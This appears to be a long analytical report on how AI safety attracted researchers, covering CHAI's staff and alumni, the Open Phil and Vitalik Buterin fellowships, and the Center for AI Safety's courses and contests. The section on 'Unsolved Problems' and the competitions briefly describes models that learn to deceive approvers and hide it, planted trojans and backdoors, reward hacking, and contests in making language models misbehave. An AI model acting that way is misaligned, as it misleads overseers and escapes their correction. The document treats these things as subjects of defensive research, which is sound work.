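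These gaps helped make the game a good research problem. Anyone who knows a little decision theory can follow it in an afternoon, and relaxing one of the assumptions may yield another paper. Smitha Milli and colleagues studied obedience more generally the same year, and found that a robot serves people best when it obeys some orders and refuses others. Another CHAI paper from 2017 addressed the robot's false confidence by treating the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, likely to be right in the situations the designer had in mind and unreliable elsewhere. By 2018 two newer CHAI students, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, had helped write a sequel.

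So the problem gave new arrivals something to work on, but it is much harder to say whether it brought them in. Shah and Gleave had already joined CHAI when they worked on the sequel. The follow-up papers in Russell's report are all by CHAI's own people, as one would expect in a list of CHAI's output, so they don't show whether researchers elsewhere took up the game, let alone changed fields because of it.

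### Growth

CHAI began with Russell and seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. The usual figures for its later size are 9 faculty, 18 affiliates and about 25 PhD students. They appear in the 2022 report, but Russell had already given them in the same words in September 2020, so they describe the centre before the renewal.

| Period | People | Annual workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Russell and 7 other professors | None yet |
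| 2017 to 2019 | No headcount published in the progress reports | 30, then 50, then 90 participants |
| September 2020 | 9 faculty, 18 affiliates, about 25 PhD students | 150, online |
| Mid-2020 to end of 2021 | Added 8 affiliates, 8 graduate students and 1 postdoc; 6 students finished | Over 150, online |
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Added 4 affiliates, 2 graduate students and 3 postdocs; 4 students finished | No figure in the progress report |
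| Latest available | 10 faculty, 30 affiliates and 20 PhD students in the directory | About 250 invited in June 2026 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Russell (2023), *Progress Report*, and the latest headcount comes from CHAI's online directory, *Our People*. The directory may be out of date. One student who started in 2023 still has a biography written before the final year of an undergraduate degree at MIT, and seven of the 20 students started in 2019 or 2020 and may well have left. The number of PhD students has therefore probably not grown since 2020, and it may have fallen, although Russell had planned a modest expansion and Open Philanthropy had paid for more training. There is no sign of a surge, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same campuses.

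Not all 20 seem to work on safety, either. About a third of their biographies don't mention safety, alignment, or learning what people want. For example, Hanlin Zhu is interested in machine learning theory, and Shreyas Kapur in algorithms that learn models of the world as quickly as people do. Students with a CHAI professor as an adviser are listed in the directory, but they may do ordinary machine learning.

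Most of the growth was in affiliates and in the workshop. The affiliates include philosophers, economists, sociologists and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and nobody has to change their research to become one. CHAI reported that a later workshop drew over 200 people, a record at the time. The centre invited about 250 to the tenth, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

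A little over half of the participants in 2020 told the centre that the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. This is one of the few figures CHAI has published about its effect on other researchers. But past participants recommended the new ones, and Russell said most of the guests already had a strong interest in reducing existential risk from AI. The figure may therefore include people who moved from one safety problem to another, rather than new recruits to the field.

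### Where the former PhD students went

The directory lists 15 former PhD students. Seven went to safety organisations or safety teams, three became professors, and five work elsewhere in AI.

| Former student | PhD | Position listed by CHAI | Background or route, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR AI | Master's in machine learning at Cambridge |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety | Not given |
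| Daniel Filan | Dates not given | Research manager, MATS | Worked on self-modifying AI in 2016 |
| Lawrence Chan | Start not given | Technical staff, METR | Applied machine learning to forecasting |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Safety team, Google DeepMind | Switched from programming languages out of concern |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team, OpenAI | Computer vision and planning |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Head of community, FAR AI | Cognitive science |
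| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Professor, Stanford | Collaboration with Dragan |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Professor, MIT | Turned to safety during the PhD |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Professor, Princeton | Took Russell's 2016 course |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Theoretical computer science |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Not given |
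| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | AI and society group, Meta | A CHAI course helped |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Research scientist, Cruise | Mathematics and computer science |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Chief executive, Hortus AI | Philosophy and social theory |

FAR AI does safety research, MATS trains safety researchers, and METR tests what AI models can do. The progress reports confirm several of the jobs, but they also come from CHAI. Some entries are clearly out of date. Chan's biography describes a PhD still under way, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. The dates are also approximate. Russell's 2020 report puts the end of Fisac's PhD in 2019, and Kurutach graduated in 2021.

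At least three people are missing from the 15. Scott Emmons, who did his PhD with Russell and now works at Google DeepMind, appears among the affiliates. In 2023, Russell also named Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy as recent graduates. Rashidinejad was then taking a postdoc at Berkeley, and Bajcsy was taking a professorship at Carnegie Mellon. Adding these three changes the share at safety organisations or on safety teams from 7 in 15 to 7 in 18, or to 8 in 18 if one counts Emmons, who is interested in alignment.

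Job titles are a crude measure of retention. Dennis and Watkins might be doing safety research at companies that employ thousands of people for other purposes. Russell would count Milli's work on how Twitter's ranking algorithm affects its users as safety, because he regards social media feeds as an early case of machines pursuing the wrong objective, but a funder worried about global catastrophe might not. Kurutach, whose thesis was called *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*, may never have entered safety, and if so, he shouldn't be counted as someone CHAI failed to retain.

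Still, seven is a high number for a group this size, and several of the seven have stayed for years. Shah went to DeepMind's safety team straight after his PhD. Gleave and Hendrycks run organisations that employ other safety researchers. If CHAI had any part in bringing those two into the field, its effect is larger than the table shows.

### Students who were there before the centre

Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac, Shah and Gilbert all began their PhDs before CHAI existed. Dennis, Gates and Kurutach began theirs in 2016 and would have applied months before the August grant. So at least eight of the 15 cannot have chosen Berkeley because of CHAI. These eight are the most useful cases for judging what would have happened without CHAI, since they had already begun or planned a PhD.

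Shah's case is the clearest. He started in 2014 on program synthesis, which means getting computers to write programs from a description of what they should do. CHAI says he then became convinced that building safe AI was important, and he joined the centre in autumn 2017, in his fourth year, which makes his entry concern-first. CHAI let him act on his concern without leaving the university or starting a new PhD. Without the centre, he might have finished his thesis on program synthesis and moved into safety afterwards, so CHAI may have gained the field a few years of his work rather than his whole career.

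One of Shah's papers, accepted at ICLR in 2019, took up the problem of side effects from "Concrete Problems". People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the state of the room is evidence of what they want. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have avoided knocking it over. Shah also started a weekly newsletter on alignment research, which had over 1,700 subscribers by 2020. Publishable problems evidently mattered to his career once he had decided to work on safety.

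Fisac, who came from ordinary robotics and moved much of his work towards human-compatible AI, is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. He had been at Berkeley since 2013, working on robots that avoid collisions, and became interested in CHAI's mission when he took a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016. Russell counted 12 of the 21 papers Fisac wrote between July 2016 and September 2020 as directly related to CHAI's goals. But the course came before the grant and the centre, so Russell's teaching might have had the same effect without the centre, although the seminars that Fisac then attended regularly may have kept him interested.

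Sadigh came to CHAI through a research problem that she may already have had. She was a student in another Berkeley laboratory and began working with Dragan because she wanted to represent people formally in her research. Russell classed 33 of her 44 papers since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals, and called her work highly relevant to alignment. One of his examples is a study of reducing congestion on roads shared by human drivers and autonomous vehicles, which he valued as an early case of many people and many AI systems interacting. A specialist in human–robot interaction could easily have written it without any interest in AI safety. Her PhD also ended within about a year of the grant. The problem may have drawn her into AI safety, or Russell, the centre's director, may have relabelled her existing line of research as safety work.

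Hadfield-Menell's work turned towards safety while he was at Berkeley. In 2016 he and his advisers described a game in which a robot has to learn a person's goals by cooperating with them, and much of CHAI's later research built on it. CHAI does not say whether he was worried about AI risk before he became interested in the technical problem, or the other way round. But his later career is good evidence for the publishing strategy. As far as Russell knew, he was the first person to get a faculty post at a major university after giving a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. In 2013 a student might sensibly have feared that such a subject would end an academic career. This is only one appointment, but other students would have noticed it.

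### Students who came later

Once CHAI existed, it could attract people who had already decided to work on safety. Before joining, Rachel Freedman had co-founded a society at Oxford to discuss existential risk. Erik Jenner wanted to use his career to help ensure that AI had a positive impact when he first came as an intern, and he later returned for a PhD. Steven Wang, a research engineer, became interested in safety after reading a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. All three would probably have looked for safety work regardless of what Berkeley offered.

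Gleave's route is harder to classify. He came in 2017 from a machine learning group at Cambridge and worked on problems that any machine learning researcher would recognise. In one project, he and his colleagues trained a player to defeat a capable opponent in simulated games by making moves that looked almost random but caused the opponent to fail. ICLR accepted the paper in 2020, and a later team that included Gleave beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that Russell said no human would fall for. Gleave volunteered with 80,000 Hours during his PhD, which suggests that he was concerned about AI by then but doesn't show why he came to Berkeley.

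A few people may fit the opposite pattern. As an undergraduate, Toyer worked on recognising body positions in video and on automated planning. He joined CHAI in 2018 and later moved to OpenAI's safety team. Dennis came from theoretical computer science, and Milli's interest came partly from CHAI's courses. Any of them might have come for an interesting problem, but CHAI does not give their motives, and people who are worried about AI can also have ordinary research backgrounds.

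The students' accounts of what they valued lean towards concern as their motive. They thought the informal side of CHAI did more for their development than the seminars and courses, and Russell listed a sense of shared purpose and the "freedom to pursue morally-driven research" among its attractions. Students who wanted such freedom presumably already had moral reasons for their research. Berkeley's AI admissions committee also noticed more and more applicants naming CHAI in their statements, but Russell gave no numbers, and the increase could reflect either motive. The committee could have learned more by following the applicants who named CHAI but did not get in.

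### Professors

The professors around CHAI mostly added safety to their existing research. Abbeel's biography lists six interests, starting with deep reinforcement learning and ending with safety. Karthika Mohan, who had studied causal inference, spent four years at CHAI as a postdoc and is now a professor at Oregon State University with AI safety among her interests. Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University had worked for years on learning agents, video games and virtual characters before he became interested in how agents and people can come to trust each other safely. He spent the summer of 2019 at CHAI and later became an affiliate.

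Dragan moved further into safety. She came from robotics, and her laboratory studies how robots can work with and around people. In 2024 she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By then she had spent about eight years on research problems like the off-switch game, which may well have led her there. But she took the job after ChatGPT had made alignment a commercial priority, and the large safety team she went to lead might not have existed otherwise.

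The most explicit conversion of a senior computer scientist came from the argument in *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, wrote in praise of the book that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". There is no sign that Pearl then took up safety research, so he does not count as a recruit here. But CHAI was also trying to persuade people directly, as Pearl's case shows, so its papers were not the only thing that might have changed their minds.

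Professors can extend a centre's influence by training students. Erdem Bıyık did his PhD with Sadigh at Stanford, came to CHAI as a postdoc and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. But he studies how robots can learn from human feedback, and it is doubtful whether that work, like Sadigh's, counts as safety research, so it is also unclear whether he is a second-generation recruit.

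### Two neighbouring groups

Two of CHAI's affiliates lead their own safety groups. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", runs one at Berkeley. He studies how to keep models reliable when the data change, how to infer human values without inviting reward hacking, and how people can oversee systems too large for anyone to understand in detail. These are recognisably the problems in that 2016 paper, and a student could work on any of them without having a view about human extinction.

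David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, says more directly that his purpose is to reduce the risk of extinction from AI that has escaped human control. In building his group at Cambridge, he looked for people who understood machine learning and already cared about this risk, then let his seven PhD students choose their own research directions. Steinhardt's topics could more easily have attracted students who were interested in the research problems before they cared about safety, but we can't tell how many joined that way without a list of his former students and their reasons for joining.

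The groups also share people. CHAI counts Dan Hendrycks, who later taught courses on machine learning safety, as a former student. But most of his papers in Russell's 2022 report were joint work with Steinhardt and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who specialises in security. CHAI and Steinhardt's group could each fairly include Hendrycks in a count of the safety researchers they had trained.

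## Fellowships for machine learning PhD students

Open Philanthropy could count Hendrycks too, because it awarded him a fellowship in 2020. Its Open Phil AI Fellowship supported 41 machine learning PhD students in five classes between 2018 and 2022, at an estimated cost of $9 million. Many of them were not working on safety when they applied, so the programme is a fair test of whether money and a community can move mainstream students into the field. It probably moved only a few. In the first class, the fellows known to have later worked on safety, or on something close to it, had published on such problems before the award. Some of the 2020 class moved into safety afterwards, but by then language models and jobs at AI companies were also drawing people in.

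### A fellowship without a set topic

Open Philanthropy's fellowship was open to full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning, in any country and any year of the degree, and to people about to start a PhD. According to *AI Fellowship*, fellows received $40,000 a year to live on, their tuition and fees, and another $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, until the end of their fifth year. They could move to another university, take internships wherever they liked, and change topics within AI. The funder wanted excellent researchers to "think through for themselves" which work was most valuable. In practice, a student with their own funding still usually needs to work on something their adviser finds interesting.

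Applicants sent a CV, up to three letters of recommendation and a two-page statement about their research. Two members of staff, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, and some outside machine learning researchers read the statements. A student could succeed by proposing work that Open Philanthropy considered directly valuable, or by reasoning carefully about how their research bore on catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy thought it could learn more from applicants' motives and reasoning than from their immediate plans. Students who had never done safety research could therefore win a fellowship, but they were not typical machine learning students, because they had to show some interest in AI's long-term effects.

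Open Philanthropy also gave applicants a list of publishable safety problems. It pointed them to "Concrete Problems", which four of its technical advisers had co-written, and described three areas of its own: reward learning (training systems to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down), reliability in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The fellowship therefore offered problems, money and peers, and if hardly anyone changed research direction, even all three together were not enough to draw researchers into safety.

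The funder's wording narrowed over time. In October 2020, The GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) described the fellowship as open to students interested in any research topic within AI. On a later version of its own page, which mentions Anthropic and so dates from 2021 or later, the funder asked for research that makes a global catastrophe from AI less likely. But it still looked for students outside the safety community. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised the last round to a mailing list for women in machine learning and asked for students who wanted to make the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a focus of their work.

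### The five classes

The last column of the table counts fellows whose biographies, published with the awards, mention learning what people want or aligning AI with it.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost | Biographies that mention human values or goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 | 2 |
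| 2021 | 5 | At least 397 | $1,300,000 | 2 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not published | $1,840,000 | 7 |

The costs are estimates because tuition and exchange rates change. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* put the first class at $1,135,000, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* later gave a figure $110,000 higher. The 2021 figures are less certain. Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1.3 million, but Open Philanthropy now reports four fellows and $1 million, though it still lists five people. Perhaps one of them gave up the award, since the $300,000 difference is roughly the cost of one fellow that year.

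Applications more than doubled between Open Philanthropy's second and third fellowship classes, then rose only slightly. By 2020, hundreds of students were willing to write two pages about the long-term effects of AI for a chance at the money, which is some evidence that the subject no longer seemed embarrassing. They didn't necessarily want to work on safety, because the award paid $50,000 a year plus tuition and fellows could continue their existing research. Students who already had funding could also apply. Machine learning departments were growing too, and some people may have applied more than once.

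Open Philanthropy turned down about 1,100 applications in the first four rounds. The students who nearly won fellowships would make a good comparison group, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published what they went on to do.

### Fellows from outside safety

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum cited the fellowship as an example of funders supporting early-career safety researchers, and argued for more such scholarships. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme and investigated the grant for the 2020 class with Daniel Dewey, replied that most of the fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers. The other person answered that the justification for funding them must then be quite different.

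Olsson did not set out the whole case for the programme, but recruitment is an obvious possible reason for it. Another is prestige, since outstanding students holding a fellowship associated with AI risk might make the subject more respectable, even if they never worked on safety. Open Philanthropy also separately funded students who were already committed. In 2018 it gave about $159,000 in scholarships to two researchers, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned" people early in their careers.

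Her description fits the early classes well. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow, had built the first AI program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, was working on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He co-founded the language model company Cohere, also in 2019. Both had excellent prospects outside safety and no obvious reason to move into it.

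It fits the 2022 class badly. Open Philanthropy chose Lauro Langosco, whose primary research interest was already alignment, and Adam Gleave, who was in the fifth year of a PhD on related problems. Five of the eleven had studied, interned or done research with CHAI. The programme may have helped these people stay in safety or given them more freedom, but it could not have recruited them. Because of the drift, anyone who counted how many fellows from all five classes now work on safety would also credit the fellowship for people who were already safety researchers when it chose them.

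### The class of 2018

The first class is therefore the best one to follow, and its members have had eight years to change direction. In the table below, a fellow's later work counts as "safety" if its main subject is making AI systems safe, and as "mixed" if it includes reliability, reward learning or interpretability alongside other subjects or mainly for other purposes. Work on none of these is "other AI". "Unknown" means there is too little evidence to classify the fellow. The column on earlier papers uses the same three topics.

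| Fellow | Research at the time of the award | Earlier paper on a safety topic | Later work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Provably reliable and fair machine learning | Yes | Robustness and safety of frontier models | Safety |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn without dangerous mistakes | Yes | Safe exploration and optimisation at Bosch | Mixed |
| Ruth Fong | Explaining the inside of neural networks | Yes | Explaining image models | Mixed |
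| Chris Maddison | Tools for inference and optimisation | No | Learning from scarce data, medicine and biology | Other AI |
| Noam Brown | Strategy in games with hidden information | No | Reasoning models at OpenAI | Other AI |
| Jon Gauthier | How people acquire and understand language | No | Not established | Unknown |
| Michael Janner | Flexible problem-solving | No | Not established | Unknown |

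All three fellows who had already written a paper on a safety topic kept working on safety. Of the four who had not, two did not move into safety, and it is not known whether the other two did. Even if both did, the fellowship recruited at most two of its seven fellows, and those two might have moved for other reasons.

Raghunathan is the success of the class. She is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and an April 2026 talk announcement from Princeton University describes her as studying how frontier models fail, in order to make them robust and safe. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* places her project under AI safety and security. But she had found a publishable safety problem, and a colleague who cared about safety, before the award. By early 2018, she and co-authors including Steinhardt had published a method for proving that an image classifier would resist small malicious changes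 to its input.

She could still count as a recruit under a stricter rule. Open Philanthropy warned that not all work on its listed topics would be relevant to alignment, and someone could reasonably classify the 2018 paper as ordinary computer security. Her later research on frontier models would then be a change of direction, though only a partial one. ML Anthology's *Raghunathan, Aditi* lists recent papers on attacks against AI agents, but also one on how the numerical precision used in training affects a model's performance. The timing doesn't favour the fellowship over other causes, because many researchers turned to language models in those years. Open Philanthropy did help her to continue, however, as ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan* names it among the supporters of her research group.

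Berkenkamp's case shows why the word "safe" in a paper's title is weak evidence of recruitment. He studies how a robot can learn without breaking anything, which is one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, and he has stayed with the subject for about a decade. Bosch, his employer, lists safe exploration among his fields, and TU Darmstadt's page *Alessandro Giacomo Bottero* lists a 2026 paper on safe optimisation that Berkenkamp co-wrote. But he had chosen the topic before the fellowship began, and an engineering company has its own reasons for wanting machines that learn safely.

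Maddison is the clearest case of a fellow who continued in research but worked on other problems. He had been a founding member of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing project, and is now a professor at Toronto. His personal page, *Chris J. Maddison*, describes research on how the structure of data gives rise to a model's abilities, and on systems for medicine and biology that can learn from less data. This is hardly a failure of the fellowship, which left him free to decide which research was most valuable, but it does not count as recruitment to safety research.

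### Possible recruits in later classes

The 2020 class seems to support the recruiting claim better. When Dami Choi won the award, she was working on making neural networks faster to train, more reliable and more interpretable. By 2024 she was at Transluce, a nonprofit that Steinhardt co-founded, where she helped develop automatic descriptions of what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Alex Tamkin studied how systems learn general-purpose representations of the world, and later went to Anthropic to study how people use its models. Ethan Perez had worked on systems that answer questions about images, and has since led safety research at Anthropic.

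Any of the three might have been a recruit. Perez had started to change direction before the award, since his biography already describes training systems to answer questions that people cannot, which is very close to scalable oversight. Choi and Tamkin moved after language models had become the centre of the field and safety groups were hiring. The fellowship may have introduced them to the right people, but an internship or a conference could have done the same. Two other fellows from the later classes are easier to rule out. Hendrycks said in 2020 that his research tried to make the components of safe AI concrete, and Smitha Milli had published on obedience in robots two years before her 2019 award.

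The programme's cost per recruit depends heavily on how many fellows it drew into safety. If it drew in five of the 41, Open Philanthropy spent about $1.8 million per recruit, and if it drew in fifteen, about $600,000. Both figures leave out anything else the fellowship achieved, such as keeping people in the field or making the subject more respectable.

### The Vitalik Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute has run a second programme since 2021, named after Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. It offers almost the same funding, with tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research. But the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* requires students to work on existential safety, meaning research to prevent AI from causing human extinction or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. At least in earlier rounds, an applicant's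 adviser also had to confirm their support for such work.

The institute's definition excludes some of the problems that made safety research easy to publish. Preventing self-driving cars from crashing does not qualify by itself, and neither does making AI systems generally more competent. Interpretability research qualifies only to the extent that it helps predict whether a system might cause a catastrophe. Under this definition, Berkenkamp's work on robots would need a plausible connection to human extinction, and Maddison would be unlikely to qualify.

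The programme has therefore selected fellows for their concern from the start. It lists 15 PhD fellows, eight from 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. Five of the 2022 fellows also belong to the last Open Philanthropy class, because the two funders split the cost of supporting them. One of those five, Erik Jenner, could also be counted by CHAI, so adding the three groups' totals could count him three times.

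Fellows chosen in this way provide little evidence about problem-first entry, but their work can show what concerned students do with publishable problems. Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhijing Jin is now an assistant professor at Toronto, and her group has published safety papers at several major conferences. One, at NeurIPS 2024, tested whether a society of language model agents could share a resource without using it up. These careers suggest that the academic route works for people who want to take it. The Future of Life Institute does not report how many fellows stayed in safety or compare them with rejected applicants.

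The two funders might also disagree about what counts as staying. The institute considers it a net loss for humanity if a fellow goes to work for a company racing to build AI more capable than people, even on a safety team, unless the company pushes for strong, binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows who take such a job within two years must agree to donate half of their pay to charity. Somebody who left a PhD for Anthropic's safety team would count as retained under the definition used here, but the institute would consider the move a loss.

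### After the fellowships

Neither funder seems to have published an evaluation of its fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* lists the arrival of the second class as a highlight of the year, which doesn't show what the fellows did with the money. The Future of Life Institute credits its fellows with a deep and lasting impact, but it has offered examples of their papers rather than a measurement of that impact.

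Open Philanthropy announced no class after 2022. It stopped accepting applications and paused the programme until further notice, without giving a reason. It may have been disappointed with the fellowship, or so many students may have wanted to work on safety by then that attracting more no longer seemed urgent. The Future of Life Institute is also taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its programme, and has given no date for a decision.

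Newer funding tends to be tied to specific research or to a commitment from the recipient. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can work together, offers PhD students up to $40,000 a year for living costs but renews the money only if they keep working on its subject. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) prioritizes 21 named areas when it funds technical safety research, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 people since early 2025 for short fellowships on its own safety questions. These conditions make the money more likely to pay for safety research, but they also give students more reason to relabel their existing work than the Open Phil fellowship did, since its fellows could change topics without losing the award.

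The closest replacement from the same funder is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which pays for graduate study, internships and periods of independent study, among other things. It is open to people at any career stage but favours those who have thought deeply about catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving also considers whether the money would make a difference, which it did not do for the old fellowship, and may turn down an otherwise promising applicant who can get equivalent support elsewhere.

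The programme's own examples are mostly people who were already worried about AI safety. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who became convinced that AI safety was urgent after an introductory course. A grant paid for her master's degree in machine learning, and after an internship at CHAI she joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai had left a biology software start-up and decided that AI safety was among the most important problems he could work on. A grant covered his living costs while he looked for a way in, and he now tests whether AI models could help with dangerous biology. These are success stories that the funder chose to publish, but Cai did estimate that his move into safety would have taken several months longer without the money.

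## Courses, workshops and prizes in machine learning safety

Open Philanthropy's fellows, including Dan Hendrycks, could choose their own research topics. In 2021, while a PhD student at Berkeley, Hendrycks led the writing of a new list of publishable safety problems for other researchers. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit he directs, later ran courses, workshops and prizes based on the list. This was the most deliberate attempt to recruit machine learning researchers through research problems, and hundreds of people took part. But the summer programme mostly taught students who had already come across AI safety, and the centre could only guess how much its events changed anyone's later research.

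### A list of things to measure

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* to revise and expand "Concrete Problems", using what had been learned in the five years since. Two of the four authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, had co-written the earlier paper. The new agenda went beyond accidents to cover attackers, criminals and governments making decisions in a crisis. It also put more weight on large language models, which had begun to show abilities their designers had not planned.

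| Area | What might go wrong | What a researcher could build |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A self-driving car obeys a stop sign printed on somebody's shirt | A benchmark of rare and extreme conditions |
| Monitoring | A face recognition system lets in anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery | A detector for hidden triggers of this kind |
| Alignment | An agent in a boat-racing game scores highly by crashing into other boats | A test for loopholes in a learned reward |
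| External safety | A hacker takes over an AI system through a flaw in ordinary software | A model that finds and repairs insecure code |

Hendrycks and colleagues explained why each problem mattered and listed things to try, mostly datasets, simulated environments, detectors or training methods. One problem was calibration, or making a model's confidence match how often it is right. If a model makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 750 of them right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A student can measure that gap, try to shrink it, and then check whether the improvement holds on data unlike the training data, which Hendrycks and colleagues considered the harder task. Calibration matters for safety because people supervising a model need to know when to overrule it, but the student could write the whole paper without thinking about that.

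Hendrycks and colleagues treated more speculative worries in the same way. A model trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people, because deception can earn approval, and might hide this from anyone checking. Nobody could study such a model directly in 2021, but researchers could plant a hidden behaviour (called a trojan or backdoor) in an ordinary model and see whether somebody else could find it. They suggested a contest between attackers and auditors, partly to start research on hidden behaviour in general. Another of their proposals, building a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, was harder to turn into an experiment.

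As with "Concrete Problems", many of these problems already had a literature, so researchers could easily relabel existing work as safety research. Robustness to attack is the best example. Researchers usually let an attacker change an image *x* to *x* + *δ*, with the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, kept below a small limit, and measured how often the model still got the answer right. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against focusing on this simplification alone, since someone disguising a computer virus doesn't need it to look like any particular harmless program. They asked for work on attacks that people can see or that the defender has not anticipated. Taking that advice would have only slightly changed what a researcher studied.

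### The summer programme of 2022

The centre's online course, Introduction to ML Safety, taught the same four areas. In the summer of 2022 it was the last taught part of ML Safety Scholars, a programme mostly for undergraduates. Students spent two weeks on machine learning, then three on deep learning and three on safety. The *ML Safety Scholars Curriculum* lists material from an MIT course for the first two weeks. An optional final project brought the programme to ten weeks. The programme also included programming exercises, discussions and broader readings on whether AI might threaten human survival. Students had to summarise research papers and name a strength and a weakness of each, which one student said felt like "roleplaying as a researcher".

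The programme paid $4,500 to students who finished everything and $4,000 to those who skipped the project. More than 450 people applied and the centre admitted just over 100, according to Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme. Of the students admitted, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 people) and wanting to spend the time on something else (12). Many students had assumed the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which he thought the stipend had probably encouraged.

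Few of the graduates were new to the subject. Woodside found that 90% had already encountered effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book about AI safety, and 29% had completed an introductory safety course or a similar reading group. Only 34% had taken a university course in machine learning or deep learning. This is roughly the reverse of Karnofsky's plan to bring safety to people who already knew machine learning. It is also what one would expect given that the advertising appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong (a site where people had discussed AI risk for years) and through effective altruism groups.

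At the end, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. That is 70% of graduates but about 42% of everyone admitted, if none of the dropouts changed their minds. Woodside did not survey the dropouts in the same way. The graduates answered only once, after the programme, so they had to remember what they had thought before it. Their answers were anonymous, which makes flattery less likely, although they had to complete the survey to receive their final payment.

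Woodside concluded that many students were actively trying to work in AI safety and that the programme had made them more confident in that choice. It made some others less confident, which he did not think was necessarily bad, since many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. Most graduates would not have taken part without the stipend, so the money changed how they spent the summer, but it is less clear that it changed their careers. About six of the 63 had had no earlier contact with safety or effective altruism, and these are the most likely to be recruits in the sense used here. Some of the others may also have been recruits, since having read one book does not mean having chosen a career. Woodside planned to survey the students again the following spring, which he called the real test of the programme.

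### Later courses

The centre did not continue the Scholars programme. In 2023 it ran Introduction to ML Safety online for two groups, with about 100 students, researchers and engineers in total (Center for AI Safety, 2023). The centre's *Field Building* page describes discussion groups and mentoring for participants. The course was cheaper than paying undergraduates for a summer, and it reached some people who already worked in the field.

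Since then the teaching seems to have moved away from research problems. The centre published a textbook that draws on economics and philosophy as well as engineering, and launched an online course with 240 participants in 2024 (Center for AI Safety, 2024). The course it now offers with Coursera, a teaching website, covers what drives AI development and the major risks, such as malicious use (Center for AI Safety, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*). Such a course may persuade more people to worry about AI, and that worry is probably how it would recruit any researchers, since it is less likely to give a PhD student something to work on.

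Universities have also begun to teach safety for credit. Boaz Barak, for example, taught a course on it at Harvard in autumn 2025. Computer science students who choose safety from many options are closer to the people Karnofsky had in mind than students who apply to a safety programme. A popular course could provide much better evidence if the department allocated places by lottery and tracked the students who missed out.

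### Competitions and conference events

The centre aimed its other programmes at people who were already researchers. In 2022 it helped turn the proposed contest between attackers and auditors into the Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS competition with $50,000 in prizes. Entrants had to find and analyse trojans hidden in neural networks. The following year's competition added a track on making language models misbehave, and more than 125 teams made over 3,400 submissions. Teams averaged about 27 submissions each, so the submission count mostly reflects repeated attempts to improve scores. The centre also helped organise social events on ML safety at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, and about 300 researchers attended each.

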